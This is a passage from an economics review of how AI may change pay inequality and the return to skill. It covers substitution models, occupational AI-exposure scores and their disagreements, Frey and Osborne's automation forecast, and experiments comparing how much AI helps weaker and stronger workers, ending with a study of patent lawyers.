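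The most doubtful assumption is that a unit of AI is a perfect substitute for a graduate. Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Skill Premium*, drop it. They show that AI lowers the premium only if it substitutes for high-skill workers more easily than low-skill workers do. To see why, suppose that AI and graduates together produce expert work, with an elasticity s between them, and that expert work combines with high school labour as before. The effect of more AI is then

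change in premium = (1/s − 1/σ) · growth in expert work

| Elasticity between AI and graduates, s | Change in premium if AI raises expert work by 10 per cent and σ is 1.4 |
|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | −6.8 log points |
| 3 | −3.6 |
| 1.4 | 0 |
| 0.67 | +7.4 |

Krusell and colleagues estimated the last value for skilled labour and the equipment of earlier decades. If AI resembles that equipment, the forecast reverses. National statistics may not show which value applies. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a 1955 result by Hendrik Houthakker. Even if no single firm can substitute one input for another, the economy as a whole can behave as though the elasticity were one, because firms differ in the mix they use.

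#### Lower barriers to entry

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, put Autor's mechanism into a model of hundreds of occupations. They had an AI model rate how much training each of 19,265 tasks requires, with and without an AI assistant. From the ratings they calculated how many more workers would qualify for each occupation, and they estimated separately how much working time AI would save there. Other things equal,

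change in log pay ≈ [(σ − 1) · G − N] / (σ + ε)

Here G is the occupation's productivity gain, N is the number of newly qualified people who would take the job, as a share of current employment, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between occupations' services. The elasticity ε measures how strongly the number of people in the occupation responds to its pay. If σ is 5, as they assume, and ε is 1, a productivity gain of 15 per cent raises pay by 10 log points. Newly qualified people equal to 30 per cent of current employment lower it by 5 log points.

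| Effect of AI in the model | Variance of log pay | Gap between the 90th percentile and the median, log points | Gap between the median and the 10th percentile, log points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 73 | 42 |
| Lower entry barriers only | 0.187 | 67 | 39 |
| Productivity gains only | 0.253 | 86 | 50 |
| Both | 0.230 | 79 | 45 |

Hosseini and Lichtinger predict that AI will increase pay inequality overall. In their forecast, lower barriers to entering occupations narrow pay gaps, as Autor suggests, but productivity gains widen them by more. AI saves the most time in expert occupations, and the very top occupations gain few new competitors because few workers are close to qualifying. People in upper-middle occupations face the most new competition. Pay rises slightly at the bottom because some workers leave for better jobs.

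That prediction depends heavily on the estimated time savings. Hosseini and Lichtinger note that Althoff and Reichardt, using a related model, found roughly even productivity gains across the pay scale, with simpler tasks strongly reducing inequality. Hosseini and Lichtinger's main results also leave out the possibility that firms replace workers with AI. When they added it, the effect ranged from a large increase in inequality to a decrease, depending on values nobody has measured well. In a version that allows for the time people need to retrain, lower barriers reduce inequality between occupations by about 9 per cent in the long run, and four-fifths of that reduction takes nine years.

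### Social skill and judgement as the scarce complement

When an input becomes cheap, people want more of whatever they have to use with it. If AI can draft, calculate and look things up at almost no cost, the bottleneck becomes the work it cannot do, such as winning a client's trust, settling a disagreement in a team or taking responsibility for a decision. The main evidence is Deming's finding that socially intensive and decision-making jobs have grown and that the pay associated with both has risen.

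*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model of how the complement gains. Some workers do what AI can do, and others help to produce AI services and have no machine substitute. While firms use both AI and the workers it can replace, the two must cost the same. If complementary workers account for a share k of the cost of AI services, and A is the productivity with which firms produce those services, then in the simplest case

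complementary wage / replaceable wage is proportional to A^(1/k)

With k at one half, a 10 per cent rise in A raises the relative pay of complementary workers by 21 per cent. The equation does not include the supply of either group. Unlike in the canonical model, training more complementary workers would therefore not reduce their pay advantage until AI had completely displaced the others. But the advantage goes to workers with any skill that AI production still needs, which could be engineering or empathy.

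Schools may reduce the supply of skills that complement AI. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, argues that AI is best at teaching the skills it is best at replacing. Schools that adopt AI because it raises test scores would then teach more of what employers will soon need less, and leave less room for persistence and similar qualities. In a pilot survey, 20 educators rated how much AI would help teach various skills. Their ratings had a moderate rank correlation (0.38) with an index of how replaceable each skill is by AI, and they thought AI much less useful for teaching non-cognitive skills. The sample is tiny, and Peterson used AI models to build the index, so the survey mainly shows that the idea is plausible.

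The forecast's weak point is that social skill will earn more only if the kind employers need is hard to find. AI cannot do a crossing guard's job, but crossing guards earn little because so many people can do it. Deming's estimates of the return to social skill are still well below those for cognitive skill. Job advertisements so far provide little evidence for the forecast. Koll and colleagues found the largest premiums for new skills in information technology and in business and data analysis, and no premium for some other kinds. However, their method counts only skills that were rare before 2012, so it would miss a rise in the price of negotiation or leadership.

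Judgement is harder to classify than social skill. Autor expects AI to help more people make good decisions, which would lower the price of judgement. Deming's account of decision-making also implies that AI could reduce the value of experience, except where a decision depends on circumstances nobody has recorded.

### Which tasks AI removes

Each of these forecasts gives AI one main effect on expert work. Autor's later research suggests that automation can raise the price of expertise in one occupation and destroy it in another. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two kinds of office worker whose jobs computers transformed:

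| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a great deal of routine work, so a forecast based on exposure alone would be the same for both. But computers took over the simpler part of the accounting clerks' work, such as recording transactions, and left them with problems that require training to solve. Their pay rose by 39 per cent while their numbers fell by almost a third. For inventory clerks, computers took over the more demanding part, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications. The remaining work was mostly counting, weighing and shelving, which almost anyone can do. Their employment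 nearly tripled, and their pay fell by 13 per cent.

Two assumptions in their model produce this pattern. A worker must be able to do all of an occupation's non-automated tasks, so the hardest of these determines who can enter. People with more expertise can do simpler work, but the reverse isn't true. Automating the simple tasks leaves the entry requirement in place and lets experts spend more time on what only they can do, which raises their pay. Automating the hardest task lets less expert workers enter, which pushes pay down.

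The model also predicts that as machines take over harder and harder tasks, pay in an expert occupation keeps rising until they take over its hardest one, and then drops abruptly to the level of unskilled work. An early rise in pay for radiologists or programmers would therefore be compatible with a later collapse.

To test these ideas, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018. They measured the expertise a task requires by how rare the words in its description are, since specialists use terms that other people rarely need. "Luminance", for instance, is almost a thousand times less common than "color". Proofreaders' average expertise rose because they lost inexpert tasks, such as laying the proof and the copy side by side, whereas dispatchers lost expert tasks, such as rerouting telegraph circuits.

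An increase in required expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation per decade was associated with 1.8 log points more pay per decade and 5.1 log points less employment. Occupations that gained tasks grew in both pay and employment. Mishel and colleagues may have found so little connection between employment and pay across occupations because a change in the amount of work moves the two in the same direction, while a change in required expertise moves them in opposite directions.

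The relationship is reliable but modest. Changes in expertise account for only about 4 per cent of the differences in pay growth that remain after allowing for broad occupational group and the number of tasks. Autor and Thompson also could not tell with confidence how much of the effect came from higher pay for the same people and how much from less skilled workers leaving. Accounting clerks who lost their jobs did not benefit from the higher average pay of those who stayed. Autor and Thompson accept it as plausible that the number of clerks fell because firms needed less bookkeeping, rather than because the work became too hard for less skilled workers.

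One early test of this idea on AI partly supports it. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that Klein Teeselink and Carey studied job advertisements in 39 countries around the release of ChatGPT. Advertised pay rose where automation raised the expertise a job required, but not where automation lowered it.

### Observations on which the forecasts disagree

All four forecasts allow some skilled workers to gain, so a few occupations with rising pay cannot decide between them. They differ more clearly on the following:

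| Observation | Skill bias continues | Expertise becomes cheap | Social skill and judgement gain | The tasks removed decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College wage premium | Rises | Falls | Depends on how many graduates do socially intensive work | No general direction |
| Return to cognitive test scores | Rises | Falls | Falls relative to the return to social skill | Varies by occupation |
| People with less training entering expert work | Few | Many, and pay there falls | Few where the work depends on personal trust | Many only where AI does the hardest tasks |
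| Pay and employment in occupations that use AI heavily | Both rise in skilled occupations | Employment rises and pay falls in expert occupations | Both rise in socially intensive occupations | Move in opposite directions |

The college premium is the easiest of these to observe but one of the least informative, because the supply of graduates and the minimum wage also affect it. Entry into expert work is more informative. If paralegals begin to do work that only lawyers did, and lawyers' pay falls, expertise has become cheaper. If the number of paralegals shrinks while those who remain earn more, AI has taken over their simpler tasks. Licensing laws make this test less reliable in medicine and law, so it should work best in occupations that anyone can legally enter, such as programming, design and translation.

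## Whether the routine and non-routine distinction still predicts what machines can do

Any forecast that depends on which tasks AI removes needs a way to identify them in advance. In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane proposed that computers could take over tasks whose steps a programmer could write down. This rule worked well for programmed computers. Firms automated payroll calculation decades before anyone automated driving.

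Systems that learn from examples do not need a programmer to write the steps down because, as Katz notes, they infer the instructions themselves. Developers collect many inputs x together with the right answers y. They then adjust the numbers w inside a general-purpose program f to make the total error as small as possible:

total error = sum over all examples of (y − f(x; w))²

Engineers building a system that reads handwriting need thousands of labelled images of digits, but nobody has to explain what makes a particular scrawl a 7. People who, in Polanyi's phrase, know more than they can tell can still supply examples. Language models learn in a similar way, by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text.

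Autor and colleagues allowed that computers might later do non-routine mental tasks. They wrote that such tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization", and noted in a footnote that neural networks were under development but had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Their account of 1960 to 1998 therefore still holds. Diagnosis is still non-routine by their definition, since nobody can write out its rules in full, but that no longer means a machine can't do it.

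### The 2003 examples in 2026

Reading the handwriting on a cheque became outdated almost immediately as an example of a non-routine task. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) had already described a neural network that read several million cheques a day.

City driving took much longer. Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo found that they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. The cars still have trouble with unusual situations. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic.

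In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (2026) compared its diagnostic system with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both asked questions and ordered tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from a medical journal, compared with 36 per cent for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. The simulation covers the reasoning in diagnosis, but not the physical examination or getting a nervous patient to mention an embarrassing symptom.

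AI has also begun to settle open questions in mathematics, a demanding case of forming and testing hypotheses. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 of the about 4,000 problems the model had attempted, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026). Mathematicians can check a proof without the laboratory work that testing a hypothesis in biology usually requires.

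Legal writing was another of the 2003 examples. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven AI models rate what current AI systems can do. The models rated preparing briefs and filing appeals as work that AI can speed up by at least half without loss of quality, and people already use Anthropic's Claude for these tasks.

The evidence on persuasion is narrower. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online with either a person or the AI model GPT-4. When given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of the comparisons where the two were not equally persuasive. Changing a stranger's opinion in a short debate is easier than selling a factory a new production line over several months, so the study covers only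 part of what salespeople do.

Of these examples, managing others has the least evidence on whether machines can do it. Software already assigns trips to ride-hailing drivers, but a manager also has to settle quarrels and decide whom to promote. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Exposure Scores* that when three AI models rated the same jobs, the ratings differed most for supervisory roles and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. These differences show uncertainty about managing, not a limit on what machines can do.

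### Checkable results as a new rule

Proofs and simulated diagnoses have right answers that someone can check. This matters because developers now improve AI systems largely through reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and learns from a score for each attempt. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) therefore proposes a different test of which tasks machines will take over, based on how easily a developer could build a practice environment for each task.

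An AI model rated 17,951 tasks from O*NET. Tasks that need a body, 43.9 per cent of the total, scored zero. The model gave every other task a mark from 1 to 10 on eight features, including whether anyone can verify the result, whether software can simulate the setting, and how quickly feedback arrives. The index for a task is

index = (average mark − 1) / 9 × 100

so a task with an average mark of 7 scores 67. Data entry keyers come top among occupations, at 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. These are largely the routine jobs of the 2003 model, because work that follows rules usually produces results that are easy to check. The old category therefore still picks out much of the most vulnerable office work. But computer and mathematical occupations have the highest average of any broad group (56), slightly above office support (53), and the 2003 model treated much of their work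 as safely non-routine.

Scores in this index depend more on seniority than on pay. The average score rises from 37 for entry-level workers to 43 for mid-level workers, then falls to 34 for executives. Tomei and Klein Teeselink found no clear link with salary after accounting for seniority. The index is a forecast, and it will be right if AI improves faster at the high-scoring tasks than at the others.

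### Three ways to score exposure

Most forecasters have replaced the 2003 rule with AI exposure scores, which estimate how far AI could perform or speed up an occupation's tasks, but not whether the workers gain or lose. The International Labour Organization, in *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), notes that earlier measures of computerisation pointed to lower-paid workers in repetitive jobs, while recent measures give higher scores to analytical, administrative and managerial work.

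In *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) measured each occupation's exposure to AI from the human abilities it requires. They asked people recruited online how closely each of about ten uses of AI, such as image recognition and translation, was related to each of the 52 abilities in O*NET, and added up the answers to get an exposure for each ability. An occupation's score is the average exposure of its abilities, weighted by how important each ability is in the job and how much of it the job requires. For example, if written comprehension had an exposure of 0.8 and physical strength 0.1, an office job with weights of 0.9 on comprehension and 0.1 on strength would score 0.73, and a roofing job with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would score 0.24.

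Webb (2020), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, extracted pairs of verbs and nouns from the titles of AI patents and looked for the same pairs in descriptions of work tasks. If many patents mention diagnosing diseases, a doctor's task of diagnosing a disease scores highly. He then averaged the task scores for each occupation. The method does not rely on anyone's opinion of what AI can do, but it depends on what inventors choose to patent and how they word the titles.

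The most widely used scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, who rated tasks directly. People and GPT-4 separately applied these labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | A language model cannot halve the time the task takes at equal quality | Repairing equipment after an inspection |
| E1, direct exposure | A language model alone can halve it | Translating or summarising a text |
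| E2, exposure with added software | A model alone cannot, but software built around it could | Negotiating a contract |

They also labelled tasks that need image recognition separately, but counted them as E2. An occupation's score is then

score = share of tasks labelled E1 + 0.5 × share labelled E2

Tasks that need extra software get half weight as a compromise, because somebody still has to build that software. People and GPT-4 gave tasks the same label only 66 per cent of the time, though they agreed much more closely on whole occupations.

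### Scoring a lawyer's job

Suppose a lawyer's job consists of five tasks. Two of them, presenting cases in court and preparing briefs, are real O*NET tasks, and their ratings are GPT-4's from 2023 and the later ones that Mouchel and colleagues published. The other three tasks, their ratings and all the time shares are made up for the example.

| Task | Share of time | 2023 rating | 2026 rating |
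|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing briefs and filing appeals | 30% | E2 | E1 |
| Drafting routine letters | 20% | E1 | E1 |
| Presenting cases to judges and juries | 20% | E2 | E0 |
| Negotiating settlements | 15% | E2 | E0 |
| Meeting witnesses | 15% | E0 | E0 |

With the 2023 ratings, 20 per cent of the lawyer's time is directly exposed and 65 per cent is exposed with added software, so the score is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.65, or 0.53. With the 2026 ratings the score is almost the same, at 0.50, even though the ratings differ for tasks that take up 65 per cent of the lawyer's time.

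The agreement also depends on giving half credit for software that does not yet exist. If E2 counts for nothing, the score rises from 0.20 with the old ratings to 0.50 with the new ones. If it counts in full, it falls from 0.85 to 0.50. Mouchel and colleagues found the same pattern across the American workforce when they counted the people in occupations that score above 0.5:

| Credit for E2 | 2023 ratings, millions of workers | 2026 ratings, millions of workers |
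|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 |

The right credit depends on whether the user wants to know what AI can do today or what it might do after firms have invested in it, so further evidence about AI cannot determine it.

How tasks are weighted matters less. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026), telemarketers score 0.900 when official "core" tasks count more than supplementary ones, and 0.859 when each task is weighted by the time it takes.

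Some occupations' scores changed a lot between the two sets of ratings. In the version that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to match actual use of Claude, paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 because so much of their work takes place live in the courtroom. But a court could record its hearings and have AI transcribe them afterwards, so the low score holds only if courts keep working as they do now. Autor and colleagues pointed out in 2003 that firms often automate a difficult task by rearranging the work around it.

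### Where the methods disagree

*Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compares the three methods across 773 occupations. The Felten scores and GPT-4's ratings from the Eloundou study have a correlation of 0.86, while Webb's scores are almost uncorrelated with either (0.03 and −0.03). Rai argues that the Felten and GPT-4 scores mostly measure how much mental work a job involves. The Felten scores have a correlation of 0.85 with an index of cognitive ability and −0.91 with one of manual ability. Their correlation with a standard measure of routine work is only −0.33, so the new scores do not simply reverse the old distinction between routine and non-routine work.

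In any study that compares pay in AI-exposed and unexposed occupations, anything else that changes pay in cognitive jobs, such as a slump in hiring by technology firms, could look like an effect of AI.

Estimates also depend on which AI model does the rating, as well as on the method. According to Northwestern's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Yin and colleagues gave several AI models the same rubric and task descriptions, and the average share of a job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14 to 51 per cent depending on the model. One of the co-authors writes in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* that conclusions about local employment reversed when the team switched to a different model's ratings. Tomei and Klein Teeselink got much more consistent results, with correlations of about 0.97 between the occupation scores from different models. Their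 more detailed questions may have helped, and they also used newer models.

Physical work needs separate exposure scores. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) reports that exposure to robots is negatively correlated with exposure to language models. The 2003 model also put cleaners in the non-routine group. They score zero in Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index because it leaves robots out, so the score is not evidence that cleaning will remain human work.

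### The forecast that 47 per cent of jobs were at high risk

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, made the best-known forecast of this kind before language models. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine job characteristics, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability above 70 per cent employed 47 per cent of American workers. Frey and Osborne thought these jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", which means by 2023 or 2033.

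Frey and Osborne estimated what would be technically possible, not how many jobs would disappear. The growth in American payrolls from about 136 million in 2013 to about 158 million in 2024 therefore refutes the popular reading of their estimate as a forecast of mass unemployment, but not the estimate itself. Some of the occupations they rated as high-risk did shrink. They gave retail salespeople a 92 per cent probability of being automatable, and shops lost sales staff over the next decade as shopping moved online. They gave waiters 94 per cent, but restaurants still employ waiters to serve tables.

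The ranking of occupations fared worse than the total, as a comparison with the ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published ten years later shows:

| Occupation | Probability of automation, Frey and Osborne | Exposure to language models, Eloundou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 4% | 83% (human raters) |
| Mathematicians | 5% | 100% (GPT-4) |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 82% (human raters) |
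| Dishwashers | 77% | 0% |
| Short-order cooks | 94% | 0% |

The two columns measure different things, because a job can be highly exposed without being automatable. But Frey and Osborne treated originality as a barrier to automation, and AI's progress in writing and mathematics contradicts that. Eloundou and colleagues found that, with other measures held constant, occupations with a higher Frey and Osborne probability of automation had slightly lower exposure to language models. Advances in robotics may still make the forecasts for dishwashers and cooks more accurate by 2033.

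Treating whole occupations as automatable inflated estimates of the share of jobs at risk. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2017), in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, used data on what individual workers do and found that the share of American jobs at high risk fell from 38 to 9 per cent once they allowed for differences between people in the same occupation.

### What people use AI for

Records of actual use provide a check on the ratings. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, sorted millions of conversations with Claude by O*NET task. Software development and writing accounted for nearly half of them. Claude was used for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36 per cent of occupations, but for at least three-quarters in only about 4 per cent. In 57 per cent of the conversations people worked with the AI, for example by asking it to improve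 a draft, and in 43 per cent they handed the task over to it.

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined newer records of this kind with the 2023 ratings. They count a task as in use only if it appears at least 100 times in their sample and GPT-4 had rated it as at least partly exposed. They then weight it by how far people delegate it:

weight = 0.5 + 0.5 × share of use that is delegated

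All use through Anthropic's programming interface, which firms build into their own software, counts as delegated. If a task has 1,000 conversations, 40 per cent of them delegated, and 200 uses through the interface, its delegated share is 600/1,200, so its weight is 0.75.

Only about 7.6 per cent of tasks pass both conditions. Mouchel and colleagues compared these records with the two sets of ratings and found that the newer ratings are the better guide to use:

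| Share of tasks with recorded Claude use | Rated E0 in 2026 | Rated E2 in 2026 | Rated E1 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated E1 in 2023 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 29.6% |
| Rated E2 in 2023 | 12.5% | 13.6% | 26.2% |

Part of this pattern comes from the method, because Mouchel and colleagues chose how to weight their seven AI raters partly by how well the combined ratings matched Claude use. That choice could not change each rater's own ratings.

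Even where both sets of raters thought AI alone could halve the time, about 70 per cent of tasks had no recorded use. People may do those tasks with other companies' products, employers may be slow to adopt AI, or the ratings may be wrong. Nearly a quarter of the tasks with recorded use were also rated in 2026 as having no exposure. One was critical care nurses' documentation of patients' medical histories, where AI can help with the notes even if it doesn't halve the time the whole task takes.

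### From an exposure score to a pay forecast

An exposure score leaves out most of what determines pay. In the example, half of the lawyer's time is directly exposed according to the 2026 ratings. If AI halves the time those tasks take, an hour's work takes 45 minutes, and the lawyer produces a third more per hour, or 29 log points. What happens to pay then depends on how much more legal work clients buy when it gets cheaper, and on how many other people can now do it. Hosseini and Lichtinger's equation for pay, which includes both, gives very different answers for the same exposure score:

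| Change in lawyers' pay, log points | No new competitors | Newly qualified competitors equal to 30 per cent of current lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Clients buy 2 per cent more for each 1 per cent fall in price | +10 | 0 |
| Clients buy 0.5 per cent more for each 1 per cent fall in price | −10 | −30 |

The calculation assumes that a 1 per cent change in pay changes the number of lawyers by 1 per cent. Autor and Thompson argue that people without a lawyer's training can enter the profession only if AI does the hardest parts of the job, so the number of new competitors depends on which tasks remain.

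The equation also treats AI as an assistant that makes lawyers more productive. If clients take a contract straight to an AI system instead of hiring a lawyer, the lawyer loses the work. The exposure score would be the same in both cases, because Eloundou and colleagues deliberately left open whether AI helps or replaces the worker.

The share of a job that AI affects also matters because workers can move the time they save to their other tasks. A lawyer who drafts faster can spend more time on negotiation and in court, but someone whose tasks are nearly all exposed has few others to move to. Katz cites Hampole and colleagues (2025), who found that effects on pay and employment depend on how much of an occupation AI directly affects. Tomei and Klein Teeselink point out that a firm will automate a task only if the wages it saves cover the cost of training a system to do it, which is less likely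 for a task that only a few people perform.

### What would settle which tasks remain human

Tests of finished work would be more informative than further ratings. The Remote Labor Index, which Lund and colleagues describe, tests AI agents on real freelance projects, with people judging whether the results are acceptable. In 2025 the agents completed only 2.5 per cent of the projects acceptably. That figure predates the models of 2026, but repeating the test on the same projects would show which kinds of work have the smallest improvements in agent performance. For tasks on which existing ratings disagree, Mouchel and colleagues recommend drawing a random sample and having people with experience of the occupation label it.

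Records of AI use should cover more than one company's customers. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) averages scores based on Claude and ChatGPT, but neither source covers the specialised software that many law firms and hospitals use. Measuring the same tasks every year would also distinguish tasks that people have not yet tried to give to AI from those they have tried and then stopped using AI for.

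Some work may stay with people for reasons that tests of ability don't measure. Eloundou and colleagues labelled prescribing medicine as only partly exposed because a person still has to make the final decision, which is as much a matter of law and trust as of skill. The best evidence will come from markets where customers can choose between a person and a machine at known prices, as passengers can in cities where robotaxis compete with human drivers. If customers keep paying more for a human doctor or teacher after AI becomes cheaper and more accurate, people will keep doing that work, and their pay could rise.

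## Whether AI helps weaker or stronger workers more

Every lawyer has the same exposure score, although AI may help a first-year associate far more than a partner, or the reverse. The return to skill should rise if AI helps able and experienced workers most, and could fall if it lets weaker workers nearly match them. Since 2022, researchers have tested which workers gain more by comparing workers who have AI with similar workers who do not. In most of these experiments, weaker workers gained more while they were using the tool. The exceptions involve open-ended business problems and tests in which the researchers took the tool away.

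### Well-defined tasks with the tool switched on

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as a press release. Everyone wrote the first piece unaided, and a random half could use ChatGPT for the second. On the second piece, the ChatGPT group took 40 per cent less time than the control group, and graders marked their work 18 per cent higher. In the control group, people who did well on the first piece tended to do well on the second. This link was much weaker in the ChatGPT group because people with poor first marks caught up. The comparison with the control group is essential because some people with poor first marks had just had a bad day and would have improved anyway.

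Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group staff, published as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. On tasks that resembled daily consulting work, people with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks and worked 25.1 per cent faster. The explainer *Who the Agent Rewards* reports that quality rose by 43 per cent among consultants who had started below average and by 17 per cent among those who had started above it. These percentages compare people with their own earlier scores, so they probably overstate how much the gap narrowed, again because some people score low at first only because they are having a bad day.

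Dell'Acqua and colleagues also gave consultants a task chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's ability. Those who used AI on it were about a fifth less likely to reach the right answer. The researchers call the frontier of AI's ability jagged because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it. Newer models would probably solve that task, but users still need to notice when a fluent answer is wrong.

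*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software firm doing their real jobs rather than set tasks. An AI system suggested replies during live chats, and agents could ignore them. Agents with the system resolved about 14 per cent more problems an hour on average. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* puts the gain at 34 per cent for novice and low-skilled agents, with minimal effects for the most experienced. The system had learned from past conversations, and less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones. In Deming's model of decisions, workers improve by seeing more cases, and the tool in effect gave novices the benefit of thousands of cases.

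The firm introduced the tool in stages rather than assigning it at random, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in a similar setting, customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but there were signs that it disrupted how top agents worked.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pooled three randomised trials of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the developer types. The trials covered 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are finished pieces of work submitted for colleagues to review. Many developers never tried Copilot, and at Microsoft only 8.5 per cent of those invited signed up in the first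 two weeks. To estimate the effect on developers who took up the offer, the study therefore divided the offer's effect on output by its effect on use. For example, if an offer raises average output by 10 per cent and use by 40 percentage points, the effect on a person who takes it up is 25 per cent.

Cui and colleagues estimate that Copilot increased pull requests by 26 per cent, with a standard error of 10.3, which gives a range of roughly 5 to 47 per cent within two standard errors. They could compare skill levels only at Microsoft, which recorded hiring dates and grades. Newer staff there were more likely to adopt Copilot (82 per cent, against 72 per cent of longer-serving staff) and gained more from it, though Cui and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Counting pull requests also leaves out much of what senior developers contribute, such as reviewing other people's code. Quality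 rose at Microsoft, where reviewers approved a larger share of the work, but fell at Accenture, where the share of code that compiled successfully dropped by 17 per cent.

### Open-ended problems

Cui and colleagues name one study with the opposite result, in which AI helped stronger performers more. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, followed 640 small-business owners in Kenya for five months. About half, chosen at random, received a business mentor built on GPT-4 and available by WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide. The mentor had no effect on average revenue or profit. Owners who had been doing well gained 15 to 20 per cent, depending on the draft of the paper, and owners who had been doing badly lost 8 to 10 per cent.

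The weaker owners asked for advice on harder problems than the stronger owners did. Unlike a support agent, who receives a customer's question and a suggested answer, an owner has to decide which question to ask and which advice to spend money on, and the tool did not supply that judgement.

"Weaker" can mean less able or worse at judging one's own ability, and *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. In its experiment, AI helped people of low ability most, as in the call centre. But among people of equal ability, it helped more if they had an accurate idea of how good they were. Suppose that AI answers correctly 80 per cent of the time and a worker 60 per cent. A worker who knows this follows the AI and gains 20 points, while one who expects to be right 90 per cent of the time ignores it and gains nothing. Caplin and colleagues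 calculate that AI would narrow performance gaps nearly twice as much if everyone judged their own ability correctly.

### Patent lawyers with and without the tool

Most of these experiments measure what people produce while AI is helping them. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (2026), by David Autor and six Google employees, also tested what 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms could do afterwards without AI. The wording of a patent's claims determines what the patent protects, so a careless phrase can deprive the client of protection. Lawyers need years of supervised practice to write claims well.

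Park (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean-language account of the paper, describes the experiment's design. Lotteries within each firm gave 90 of the 133 lawyers an AI writing assistant for three months and left the other 43 without it. The assistant could rewrite a passage, insert new text, criticise a draft and look for inconsistencies. After about 10 days and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent from an inventor's notes. At the end, working without AI, all the lawyers also corrected a patent draft full of errors. Two lawyers from an outside firm marked each piece without knowing who had written it.

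| Task | Who could use AI | Lawyers without and with access | Effect of access, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, 10 days | Those with access | 35 and 70 | +0.34 |
| Drafting, 90 days | Those with access | 31 and 67 | +0.38 |
| Correcting a faulty draft, 90 days | Nobody | 29 and 62 | +0.32 |

Junior lawyers (those with under seven years' experience) gained more than seniors on the drafting tasks. But in the unaided test, seniors who had used AI for three months scored 0.45 standard deviations above seniors who had not, while juniors showed no average gain. Autor and his co-author Tanya Rodchenko add, in Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, that the juniors' scores spread out, with more strong scores and more weak ones. In Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Autor calls the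 result "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". He thinks only lawyers who already had a sound mental model of the work could use the tool to build their own skill.

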